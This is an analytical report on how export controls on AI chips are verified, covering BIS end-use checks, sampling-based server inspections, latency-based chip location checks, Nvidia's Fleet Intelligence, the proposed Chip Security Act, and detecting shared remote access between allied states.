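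American officials have no power to enter a building in another country, so they need the buyer's cooperation and often the host government's. BIS tells the government, the company or both that a check is coming, and the embassy helps to arrange a date. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can start the process of putting a company on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the stricter Entity List.

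The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision.

- **Favourable:** the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations, and BIS takes no further action.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to another user or place. BIS should open an investigative lead and add the parties to an internal watch list, so that their future licence applications get closer scrutiny.
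- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or the officer could not find the goods. BIS should add the parties to the watch list and may nominate them for the Unverified List.

A company on the Unverified List loses licence exceptions. Before it can receive controlled goods that need no licence, it must also sign a statement agreeing, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks. BIS does not list every party it fails to verify. The inspector general reviewed 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus, and only eight led to a listing. Specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties for listing in 19 other cases.

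### The number of checks and their results

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. The year before, BIS completed just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries.

Export control officers carried out about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports 12 officers abroad, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. If those 12 carried out all the officers' checks, they averaged about 135 each. None was posted in London, Tokyo, Seoul or Canberra, though officers also travel to countries near their posts.

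BIS head Kessler asked Congress in July for money to increase the bureau's overseas enforcement officials from 25 to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the 40 new posts would be for export control officers.

Even 1,840 checks are few compared with the volume of trade. BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong over five years, during which there were 9.3 million exports. That is about one approved check for every 14,600 exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open for months or years, and that no visit had taken place in 23 of those 99. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the conclusion that its enforcement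 was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

BIS also objects to comparing checks with total exports, most of which fall outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. It points out that almost 20 per cent of its 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023 were unfavourable or unverified, and takes this as proof that the checks work. That rate shows that officers find problems when they visit suspicious buyers, but it can't be applied to buyers in general because specialists picked these cases for their risk.

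### Checks on defence goods

Two other American programmes check defence goods. The State Department runs Blue Lantern for goods that companies sell abroad under its licences, and the Defense Department runs Golden Sentry for goods that the US government sells or gives to foreign governments. Both operate under section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, whereas BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act.

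| Programme | Goods covered | Typical method | Reported findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use checks | Dual-use goods, including accelerators | Visits to selected buyers before or after shipment | Almost 20 per cent of Russia-related checks in 2022 and 2023 not favourable |
| Blue Lantern | Commercial sales of defence goods | Checks on selected licences before or after shipment | Less than a third of cases closed in 2025 unfavourable |
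| Golden Sentry | Government-to-government transfers of defence goods | Routine checks, and inventories by serial number for the most sensitive items | Overdue inventories for much of the sensitive equipment in Ukraine |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported the Blue Lantern result. The State Department, like BIS, chooses cases based on risk, so the figure does not estimate how often buyers break the rules. The Ukrainian finding comes from a January 2024 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which said inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of some $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment. An overdue inventory is not evidence of diversion, and missiles near a front line are harder to count than servers in a data center.

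American law also requires a government that receives US defence goods to get US consent before passing them to another government, even if all three countries are close allies. No such general rule applies to H100s, which would normally come under Golden Sentry only as part of a larger arms package.

### Why a check would seldom find a transfer between allies

BIS's specialists work mainly from American export and licence records, which would not include a licence-free shipment from Britain to Japan. They would need a tip or an intelligence report to learn about such a shipment.

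They might instead check Britain's original purchase, if the servers were exported from the United States, but that is also unlikely. If Britain's 5,000 servers arrived in 50 shipments and BIS checked them at the average rate for China and Hong Kong, the chance that it checked at least one would be about 0.3 per cent. AI servers are riskier than the average export, which raises the chance, but a British state data centre is a much less suspicious buyer than most, which lowers it.

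A check also covers only one transaction. An officer who comes to verify a consignment of 100 servers has no reason to ask about the other 4,900, and will give a favourable rating if those 100 are present. The host government, which normally hears about the visit in advance, may have arranged the transfer itself. It could postpone the visit or say that some of the servers are at a military site.

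Even a successful check might not change much. If the officer finds that servers are missing and A explains that B has them, there may be no violation to pursue. The result goes into a confidential file, so a third ally, C, would not learn of it. The file may also be incomplete. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 111 of the 157 checks it reviewed lacked supporting documents in BIS's case system.

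Checks are more useful when the servers arrived under a licence. If a ministry in Singapore received 1,250 servers under a BIS licence that named it as the user, an officer could compare the site with the licence, and moving the servers elsewhere could be a violation in itself.

BIS could learn of more transfers if holders had to report them. Researchers have proposed that anyone who moves more than 100 controlled AI computers abroad, or changes their owner, should have to notify BIS within a month of starting the transaction (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A's 1,250 servers would be well above that threshold. The duty would cover a shipment, or a sale in which the servers stay where they are. It wouldn't cover shared access, which changes neither the location nor the owner.

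### An inspection that could find missing servers

Suppose A has agreed to let inspectors from C verify how many servers it holds. A first declares a list of its 5,000 servers, giving the serial numbers of each server and its eight chips, the building and rack, the owner and the authorised user. A must submit the list before it knows which servers the inspectors will ask to see, and must explain any later changes.

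The inspectors then draw a random sample from the whole list, so that every server has the same chance of selection, wherever it is. If A's staff chose the servers, they would choose ones that were present, and if the inspectors only walked through the nearest hall, A could keep that hall full.

At the rack, inspectors compare the serial number on the server's case with the list. A match is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can print a label and stick it on a cheaper machine. Inspectors should therefore also read the chips' serial numbers electronically, preferably with software they bring themselves, and open a few servers to compare those numbers with the markings inside.

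Inspectors can use the makers' records to check A's list independently. Nvidia knows which chips it supplied to a server maker, and the server maker knows which chips it put into each server and where it delivered them. With both sets of records, inspectors can find invented serial numbers and servers that A bought but left off the list. But makers treat sales records as confidential, so A would have to authorise their release. The records also go out of date when technicians replace a faulty chip, so inspectors who find a mismatch should check the repair log first.

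After checking a server, inspectors can fix a numbered, tamper-evident seal across its case and the rack. Moving or opening the server breaks the seal, so on the next visit they only have to check the seal and its number. Technicians who have to break a seal to make a repair should record when and why. Skilled people can open some commercial seals without leaving obvious damage, so inspectors should still read the serial numbers of a few sealed servers on each visit.

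Cameras can cover the period between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to confirm that declared chips do not leave the data centre. They argue that governments could begin this immediately because it requires site access but no new technology.

### How many servers to check

Let N be the number of servers on the list, D the number that are missing and n the number the inspectors check. The probability that they find at least one missing server is

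P = 1 − [(N − D) / N] × [(N − D − 1) / (N − 1)] × … × [(N − D − n + 1) / (N − n + 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next server is present, given that all the earlier ones were. If 1,250 of A's 5,000 servers are gone, the first fraction is 3,750/5,000 and the second is 3,749/4,999. These fractions hardly change in a small sample, so a simpler formula is accurate enough:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ

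If a quarter of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks 11 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one absence (1 − 0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.96).

To plan a visit, the inspectors need the formula the other way round. If β is the risk they accept of finding nothing, the sample they need is approximately

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

If 50 servers are missing and inspectors accept a 5 per cent risk of failing to detect this, they need to check a sample of about 290 servers (0.0582 × 4,975.5). The table gives the sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

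| Servers missing out of 5,000 | Share of the list | Servers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 25% | 11 |
| 500 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 2% | 147 |
| 50 | 1% | 290 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1,294 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 4,750 |

The required sample size depends much more on the share of servers missing than on the number listed. If a pair of inspectors needs 15 minutes per server, checking 11 takes less than three hours and checking 290 takes about nine working days.

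A server may be missing for an innocent reason. If one per cent of A's servers are away for repair at any time, a sample of 11 has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 290 will include about three. The agreement should therefore give A a fixed period to produce a missing server or prove where it is, because without a deadline A could say that every server in B was under repair.

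Detecting a loss also takes fewer checks than measuring it. If three of the 11 servers checked are missing, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share missing from the whole list is 6 to 61 per cent, or 300 to 3,050 servers. If the inspectors then check 290 servers and find 73 missing, the interval narrows to roughly 1,000 to 1,500 servers. Inspectors could start with a small sample and move to a large one, or to a full inventory, only if something is missing.

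### Periodic and short-notice visits

The calculation assumes that A cannot return missing servers before the inspectors arrive. If C sends the 11 serial numbers a week ahead, A only has to bring back the sampled servers that are in B, probably about three, and the inspection will find nothing missing. The inspectors should therefore reveal the sample only when they reach the site.

Inspectors may still have to announce the date of a visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the wording of that American bill, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option for securing exported chips. She argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, since the holder could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal experience, and she accepts that "periodic" need not mean at regular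 intervals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could choose unannounced dates under the same wording.

How much advance notice helps A depends on what it has to hide. A site can hide surplus servers by moving them out before an inspection, but to hide a shortage, A would have to bring the missing ones back. A few days may not be enough to return 1,250 eight-chip H100 servers. At about 130 kg each, they weigh more than 160 tonnes in total, and technicians would have to reconnect every one. Fifty servers weigh 6.5 tonnes and could return from a neighbouring country overnight on a single lorry.

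A predictable inspection date is a bigger problem when the transfer is temporary. If C always inspects in January, A can lend B the servers from February to November and get them back in time. A visit on a random day of the year would have about an 83 per cent chance of falling within that ten-month loan, but only a 17 per cent chance of falling within a two-month one. With four visits on independent random days, the chance that at least one falls within the two-month loan would rise to about 52 per cent.

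Scheduled visits are more practical because the operator can arrange escorts and does not have to stop a big training run without warning. They also let an operator remove equipment and return it before the next visit, but seals partly address this. If A ships out a sealed server in February and returns it in November, inspectors who come in January should find a broken seal or one with a different number. C could therefore combine an annual visit with seals and an occasional unannounced check.

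### Cost, secrecy and military sites

On-site inspection takes a lot of labour. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers it effective but would reserve it for high-risk exports. Remote video, in which an auditor directs someone with a camera through the data centre, is cheaper. But the operator can stage the scene or generate the video with AI, so Avellar suggests using cheaper methods first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. For A and C, that could mean a video call in which C names a server at random and asks to see its serial number within minutes.

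Private auditors could also do some of the work. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes that importers of certain goods should have to hire a BIS-accredited firm to look for diversion through on-site inspections and other methods. This would spare BIS much of the cost, but it would give the auditor a financial reason to keep its client happy, so the scheme would depend on how strictly BIS supervised the firms. An auditor looking for diversion to China would need explicit instructions to report a lawful transfer to an ally.

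Inspecting a small sample costs little. Checking 11 servers takes two inspectors a day or two, including travel, while the 10,000 chips that might be missing are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimated that inspecting data centres under a much larger scheme would cost about as much as, or less than, the nuclear inspections that states already accept. But he thought states would be less willing to pay for inspections of AI, which they treated as a lower security priority.

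Secrecy is a more serious objection. A visitor in a data hall could learn what the site is for, how its network works and where its defences are weak, but inspectors don't need this information. They can check serial numbers and seals without learning what a server is computing, and A's staff can move the server's work elsewhere and disconnect its storage before anyone reads the chips electronically. A could still fear that inspectors would plant a device, and might insist on supplying and testing their equipment. C would then worry that A had altered it, so both sides might choose the equipment at random from a shared stock. There are precedents for disclosing locations. Baker notes that nearly all states have declared their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

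A defence ministry may still refuse to let foreigners in. Leaving military sites off the list would defeat the inspection, because A could explain every missing server by saying that the defence ministry had taken it. One compromise is for A's staff to bring each sampled server to a room at the edge of the base, where C's inspectors can examine it without seeing the server hall. The time limit is critical, because A could bring the server from B if it had two days instead of two hours.

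Inspectors can be domestic if the purpose is to inform A's own legislature. Auditors with security clearances from A could check the same random sample at a military site and report only whether the servers were there. C would have to decide how much to trust the auditors.

### What inspectors would find on each route

If A has shipped the servers elsewhere, C's inspectors can see that they are missing but not where they went. To trace them to B, the inspectors would need B to admit them too. If they find servers in B with serial numbers that the maker's records assign to A, they have strong evidence that the servers came from A, though they still need a contract or a witness to learn whether A sold or lent them.

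If part of A's order were redirected, inspectors using a list of the servers A received would find nothing missing. C therefore has to check A against its published order, as in compute accounting. The maker's delivery records would then show that the other 1,250 went straight to B.

If A transfers chips to B without moving them, every server will still be in its rack and every seal may be intact. The serial numbers will also match the maker's records, which name the first buyer and aren't updated after a later sale. Inspectors could notice new property labels or B's staff in the control room. They could also ask for the contract behind each entry in the list's user column, but they would be relying on the papers A chose to show them.

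Shared access leaves even less to see. Inspectors would find nothing missing, whether they checked 11 servers or all 5,000.

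## Verifying location from the chips themselves

Location verification uses technical means to confirm where a chip is, and could let an observer check thousands of accelerators a day without visiting a data centre. The method closest to general use measures how long a chip takes to reply to servers at known locations. If the chips stay connected, an observer can use these reply times to detect that servers have moved from one country to another. This is harder when the countries are neighbours, and the observer cannot tell from reply times who is using a chip.

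### How a reply time limits distance

Engineers call the server at the known place a landmark server. It checks a chip in three steps.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of the chip's public key.

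Only a holder of the private key, a secret number, can make a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature therefore identifies the chip, and the owner cannot prepare it in advance because the challenge is random. Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says modern accelerators can already prove their identity cryptographically.

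Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The challenge and the reply each have to cover the distance between server and chip, so for a round trip of t milliseconds

distance ≤ (200 × t) / 2 = 100t km

This is only an upper limit. Cables rarely run straight, messages wait in network equipment, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, so a slow reply proves very little. (Radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light through fibre. An observer who cannot rule out a radio link should use 150t.)

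If the landmark server is in London, a chip in Paris, about 344 km away, needs at least 3.4 milliseconds to reply. A chip in Tokyo, about 9,560 km away, needs at least 96 milliseconds.

| Round trip to London | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Paris? | Could it be in Tokyo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | No | No |
| 3 ms | 300 km | No | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
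| 100 ms | 10,000 km | Yes | Yes |

Timing can show that a chip in London is not in Tokyo even if network delays add tens of milliseconds to its reply. Showing that it is not in Paris allows only about three milliseconds of delay. Ruling out all of France is harder still, because the French coast is about 140 km from London and the reply must reach a London server within 1.4 milliseconds. A chip in Edinburgh, more than 500 km from London, could not reply that fast and would need a nearer server. Where allies share a land border, timing may not show which country a chip is in. Strasbourg in France and Kehl in Germany are only a few kilometres apart, which changes the reply time by less than a tenth of a millisecond.

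More servers narrow the area. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around one server, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. A server in Paris can also provide evidence that a chip has left Britain, because a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 100 km of Paris. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes software that instead combines several delays to find the chip's most likely position. The result may be more precise than the overlap, but it is an estimate and lacks the firm physical limit that each circle provides.

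### Keys, servers and regular contact

The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If an owner could copy the key, a computer in A could answer for a chip in B. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with existing chips. It also describes a more private arrangement, in which a secure device measures its distance from a landmark and reports only that it is within a permitted area.

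The observer also needs enough landmark servers in the right places, run by trustworthy operators. Avellar proposes that chipmakers run them and estimates the cost at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the chip's built-in software). Avellar thinks the system could be ready in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years and expected relatively low precision.

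Finally, the chips have to respond to location challenges regularly. Weekly challenges would show a two-month loan in eight or nine checks in a row, whereas a yearly challenge could miss it. Each check takes a fraction of a second, so the observer can check all 40,000 chips rather than a sample.

A chip may fail to reply because it is broken or switched off, or because the data centre has lost its connection, so silence does not prove a transfer. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate A would replace about 180 of its 40,000 chips a year, or three or four a week. If 10,000 stopped replying in the same week, ordinary failures would not explain it, but a power cut or a network fault might.

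The method cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and connected. It is also a poor fit for classified computers, which often have no link to the public internet. Ally A could put a landmark server inside its closed network, but then a third ally, C, would have to trust A about the server's location.

For chips that cannot respond to location checks, Avellar suggests random return requests. BIS would request a chip by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to an American embassy or a similar office. A chip that arrived by the deadline was probably already in the country. This would work better for telling whether a chip was in Britain or Japan than whether it was in Britain or France, since someone can take a chip from Paris to London in a few hours.

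### Ways the result can be wrong

A dishonest owner can delay replies to hide where a chip is. This widens the circle of possible locations, so it cannot make a distant chip appear near. An owner may also try to shorten the apparent distance by using unusually fast connections or taking control of a landmark server. To counter these tactics, Avellar proposes registering each chip at a specific location and placing many servers near likely destinations.

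These weaknesses matter more when the owner is a government. A state has authority over network operators on its territory and may host the landmark servers itself, whereas a smuggling company may struggle to interfere with a foreign network. But two allies making a lawful transfer may decline to take part in verification rather than cheat.

### Published tests

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested the timing part of the method on rented accelerators. It measured delays from known points on the internet to each machine and compared them with the machine's stated location. For two of the machines, it used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices.

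| Machine tested | Measuring points that got a reply | Radius of the smallest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine distant cities, but not Reykjavik |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site |
| Nvidia B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site |

Accuracy depended mainly on how close the nearest measuring point was. The one closest to the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km in the table. An accuracy of 44 km is easily enough to distinguish London from Paris, but 270 km might not be enough to distinguish London from Lille, which is about 245 km away.

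One of the 169 measuring points recorded a reply that was too fast for the distance because the point's registered location was wrong. Alpay and Alpay could discard it because the other 168 agreed with each other. With only three or four landmark servers, one wrong location could spoil the result.

The tests leave the harder problems open. Alpay and Alpay tried false locations for the Sofia machine in places such as New York and Mumbai, but none just across the nearest border. The chips also did not sign their replies, so the timing located the computer that answered on the network rather than the chip itself. To identify the chip, Alpay and Alpay measured tiny differences in how fast its parts reach its memory. This pattern stayed stable during six hours of heavy work and separated two chips perfectly, but the two were different models, so the result is weak evidence that the method could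 tell apart 10,000 H100s. Alpay and Alpay accept that an owner with physical control can cut the power or refuse the test.

Avellar reports a rudimentary prototype of signed replies on the H100 but gives no accuracy figure. The basic technique therefore works on the chips in the example, but there is still little public evidence of how well it would distinguish between neighbouring countries or resist an uncooperative owner.

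### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring accelerators across several data centres. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

*Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It reads data about the hardware and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program works with the H100's generation, Hopper, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the two newer generations. It could report the location of A's H100s, but that report would be easier to falsify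 than one from a Blackwell chip.

Whether the software is optional depends on the customer. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, but that enrolment was otherwise voluntary. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify location during an audit.

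The software appears to remain optional for A's own data centres, because a state supercomputing centre or a defence ministry is not a neocloud. If A's ministry rents its chips from a neocloud, the requirement would apply to that company.

The customer can see its own data, and Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool is meant to help customers verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia's access is less clear. Its cloud service collects the hardware data, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. C has no evident right to see any of this data and would probably have to ask A for it.

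The software also runs on only a small share of Nvidia's chips. The company puts the number at more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is probably no more than 1 or 2 per cent of the Hopper and Blackwell chips it has shipped.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Korea Times reported that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Like the AI OVERWATCH Act, it had been cleared for the final bill by 3 December, after what Eastland described as minimal changes, but was not yet law.

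The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June. The enacted wording could differ. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It could accept any of these:

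- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- another mechanism, or a combination, that shows with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chips to a destination of concern

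A US company can rely on its own statements only if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and parties. For example, it could require landmark checks for a data centre in Malaysia but accept annual statements for one in Britain. Many allied sites might therefore never have their reply times measured under the Act.

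The deadlines run from the date of enactment. The dates in the table assume that the President signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Assessment of possible improvements | Two years, then annually for three years | 31 December 2028 |

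Accounts of the reporting duty differ. CSIS describes the original Senate bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The June text is weaker, saying that the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm, after reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. It leaves the question of who must report to the regulations.

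The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in selling, exporting or guarding the chips. This power matters more than the reporting duty for investigating transfers between allies, but Commerce would not have to use it. Commerce could also waive the Act's requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found among other things that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

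### The dispute over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Act, says the technology exists, citing working prototypes and security features already on advanced chips. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do what the Act requires, according to Infobae. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

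Nvidia has since weakened the objection by requiring Fleet Intelligence, because a company is unlikely to make its customers use a tool that it believes cannot work. But a tool that helps honest customers track their chips may still fail against an owner who tries to evade it, and Nvidia has published no test of that.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that the Chip Security Act could create new vulnerabilities in the chips themselves. It compares the plan with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and that only one commercial phone ever used. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids back doors, kill switches and spyware.

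That reply goes somewhat further than the June text. The text says that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that restricts where a chip works, physical changes to the hardware, or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. But it does not prohibit manufacturers from adding such features, and it cannot guarantee that new firmware will be free of flaws. A mechanism that only answers challenges is less dangerous than one that can shut a chip down, but any new network service on a sensitive computer needs testing.

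The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also argues that location methods are brittle, untested at scale and in some cases easy to deceive. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, concedes that software and firmware are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smuggling, because a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is convincing for commercial smugglers but less so for a government that controls a whole site, since a way of faking one chip's location might work for all of them.

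The cost of location checks is also disputed. Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found landmark checks to be the cheapest of the Act's options, though that finding covers the expense of the checks and not lost sales. Trade groups say mandatory tracking would deter foreign buyers and give part of the market to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS has to rely on broad restrictions, which also drive customers away. The June text applies this idea through a request that Commerce recommend more flexible export rules for chips with a security mechanism.

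Allied governments could reasonably welcome a check that spares them a licence application, but worry that it could also give Washington a running record of where their computers are. The text requires Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws, which restrict where organisations may send or keep data.

### A lawful transfer under the Act

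Suppose the Act is in force in 2028 and Britain ships 1,250 servers to a Japanese ministry. The re-export would bring the servers under the Act even if Britain had bought them years earlier, because the June text covers re-exports as well as exports from the United States. Someone would have to ensure that the servers had an accepted mechanism.

The Act defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. Japan is neither, so a landmark check would confirm that chips moved there had not gone to a destination of concern, and nobody would have to warn BIS.

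The information kept on file would depend on choices that Commerce has not made. If it kept the optional record of locations and end users, BIS would see the servers' entry change from Britain to Japan. If it accepted a periodic statement that all chips were accounted for, the file might not name the country. A mechanism that reported only whether a chip was in a permitted area would produce the same result before and after the move.

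The public would not normally see the record, because the June text extends the confidentiality rule of the Export Control Reform Act to information under the new law. A British legislator or a third ally would have no right to ask for it. The new law could therefore improve what BIS knows about transfers between allies without making any of them public.

### Reply times on the four routes

Location checks are most useful for detecting a shipment. Suppose A and B have agreed to let C's landmark servers challenge their chips every week. In March, 10,000 of A's chips stop responding. In April, chips with the same keys respond to a server in Tokyo within two milliseconds, so they are within 200 km of it. C then knows which chips moved, roughly when, and where they went. If B keeps the chips disconnected, however, C can't tell whether A shipped them or retired them.

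The chips in a redirected order don't stop replying, because they were never in A. They first reply from B, so C would again need the original order to connect them with A.

When the chips change holder without moving, they respond to the same servers with the same keys and delays as before. A security mechanism would therefore not detect the change, though the duty to have one might apply because this is an in-country transfer. Commerce's optional record could show the change if somebody reported B as the new end user.

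The replies are also identical when A shares access to the chips with B, and the June text would probably not apply, because A has neither re-exported the chips nor given them a new holder. A landmark server can establish that a chip is in A, but not that B's researchers are running a job on it. To detect the job, C would need evidence of what the chip is computing and for whom.

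## Detecting shared use of chips that stay in place

If A lets B use 10,000 AI chips over a network, B gets most of the benefit of owning them. B can train a model on A's chips, download it, and keep it even if A later closes B's accounts. Meta reported using about 7 million H100-hours to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In an average month of 730 hours, 10,000 chips provide 7.3 million chip-hours, so B could train a model of that size in about a month without importing any servers.

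Using A's chips has drawbacks for B compared with owning them. A can cut B off in a crisis, and A's engineers may be able to see what B is working on. These drawbacks matter most to a defence ministry that needs computing power every day, and least to one that needs it for a single big training run.

Chinese companies have shown that renting AI chips can replace buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres in the region rented computing time on the chips to Chinese customers, who could not lawfully buy the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides more than a third of China's total computing power.

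Chip counts, customs records and location checks don't detect shared access, because the chips neither move nor change owner. An investigator therefore needs evidence of who has been using them.

### How an operator gives an ally computing time

A supercomputing centre may already share its machine among hundreds of projects, and it can add a foreign ministry in the same way.

1. The centre opens a project for B and gives it a budget, for example 7.3 million chip-hours a month. Many centres count in node-hours, where a node is one server, so the same budget would be 912,500 node-hours.
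2. B's researchers receive accounts that belong to the project, and log in over a network.
3. A researcher submits a job, specifying the program to run, the number of servers and the time it needs. A job on 128 servers for 48 hours uses 49,152 chip-hours.
4. A program called a scheduler puts the job in a queue, starts it when enough servers are free, and deducts the chip-hours from B's budget.

A shared queue suits many small jobs, but a job that needs thousands of chips could wait for weeks. To avoid this, A can reserve the machine for B at fixed times or give B a partition, a group of servers that only certain accounts can use. The table shows how each arrangement could provide the same amount of computing.

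| Arrangement | Chips available to B | Hours a month | Chip-hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated partition | 10,000 | 730 | 7.3 million |
| Half the machine, 12 hours a day | 20,000 | 365 | 7.3 million |
| Whole machine in one block | 40,000 | 182.5 | 7.3 million |
| Shared queue | Varies | Varies | Up to 7.3 million |

A's whole stock provides 29.2 million chip-hours a month, so B's share is a quarter, or 7.3 million. In practice, repairs and gaps between jobs would reduce this somewhat. If they take up 10 per cent of the time, B gets about 6.6 million chip-hours.

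The arrangement also affects what A's records contain. In a shared queue, the scheduler can log every job that B runs. If A hands over a partition of 1,250 servers and B installs its own scheduler, A's log may show only that the partition belongs to B. If B also decides who may use the partition, the arrangement is hard to distinguish from a change of holder in which the chips don't move.

### What public schemes disclose

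European governments already share supercomputers openly. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, run by the EU and participating countries, helps buy machines in return for part of their computing time, which researchers compete for. It publishes lists of the winning projects, which generally name the institution, its country and the machine, and often give the number of node-hours. A reader can therefore see, for example, that a French laboratory has won time on a Finnish supercomputer.

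The LUMI supercomputer in Finland is closer to the arrangement between A and B, because a group of countries paid for it together. Half of its computing time goes to EuroHPC, and the countries divide the other half according to their contributions. The division is public, but each country awards its share under its own rules, so how much information is available about individual users varies.

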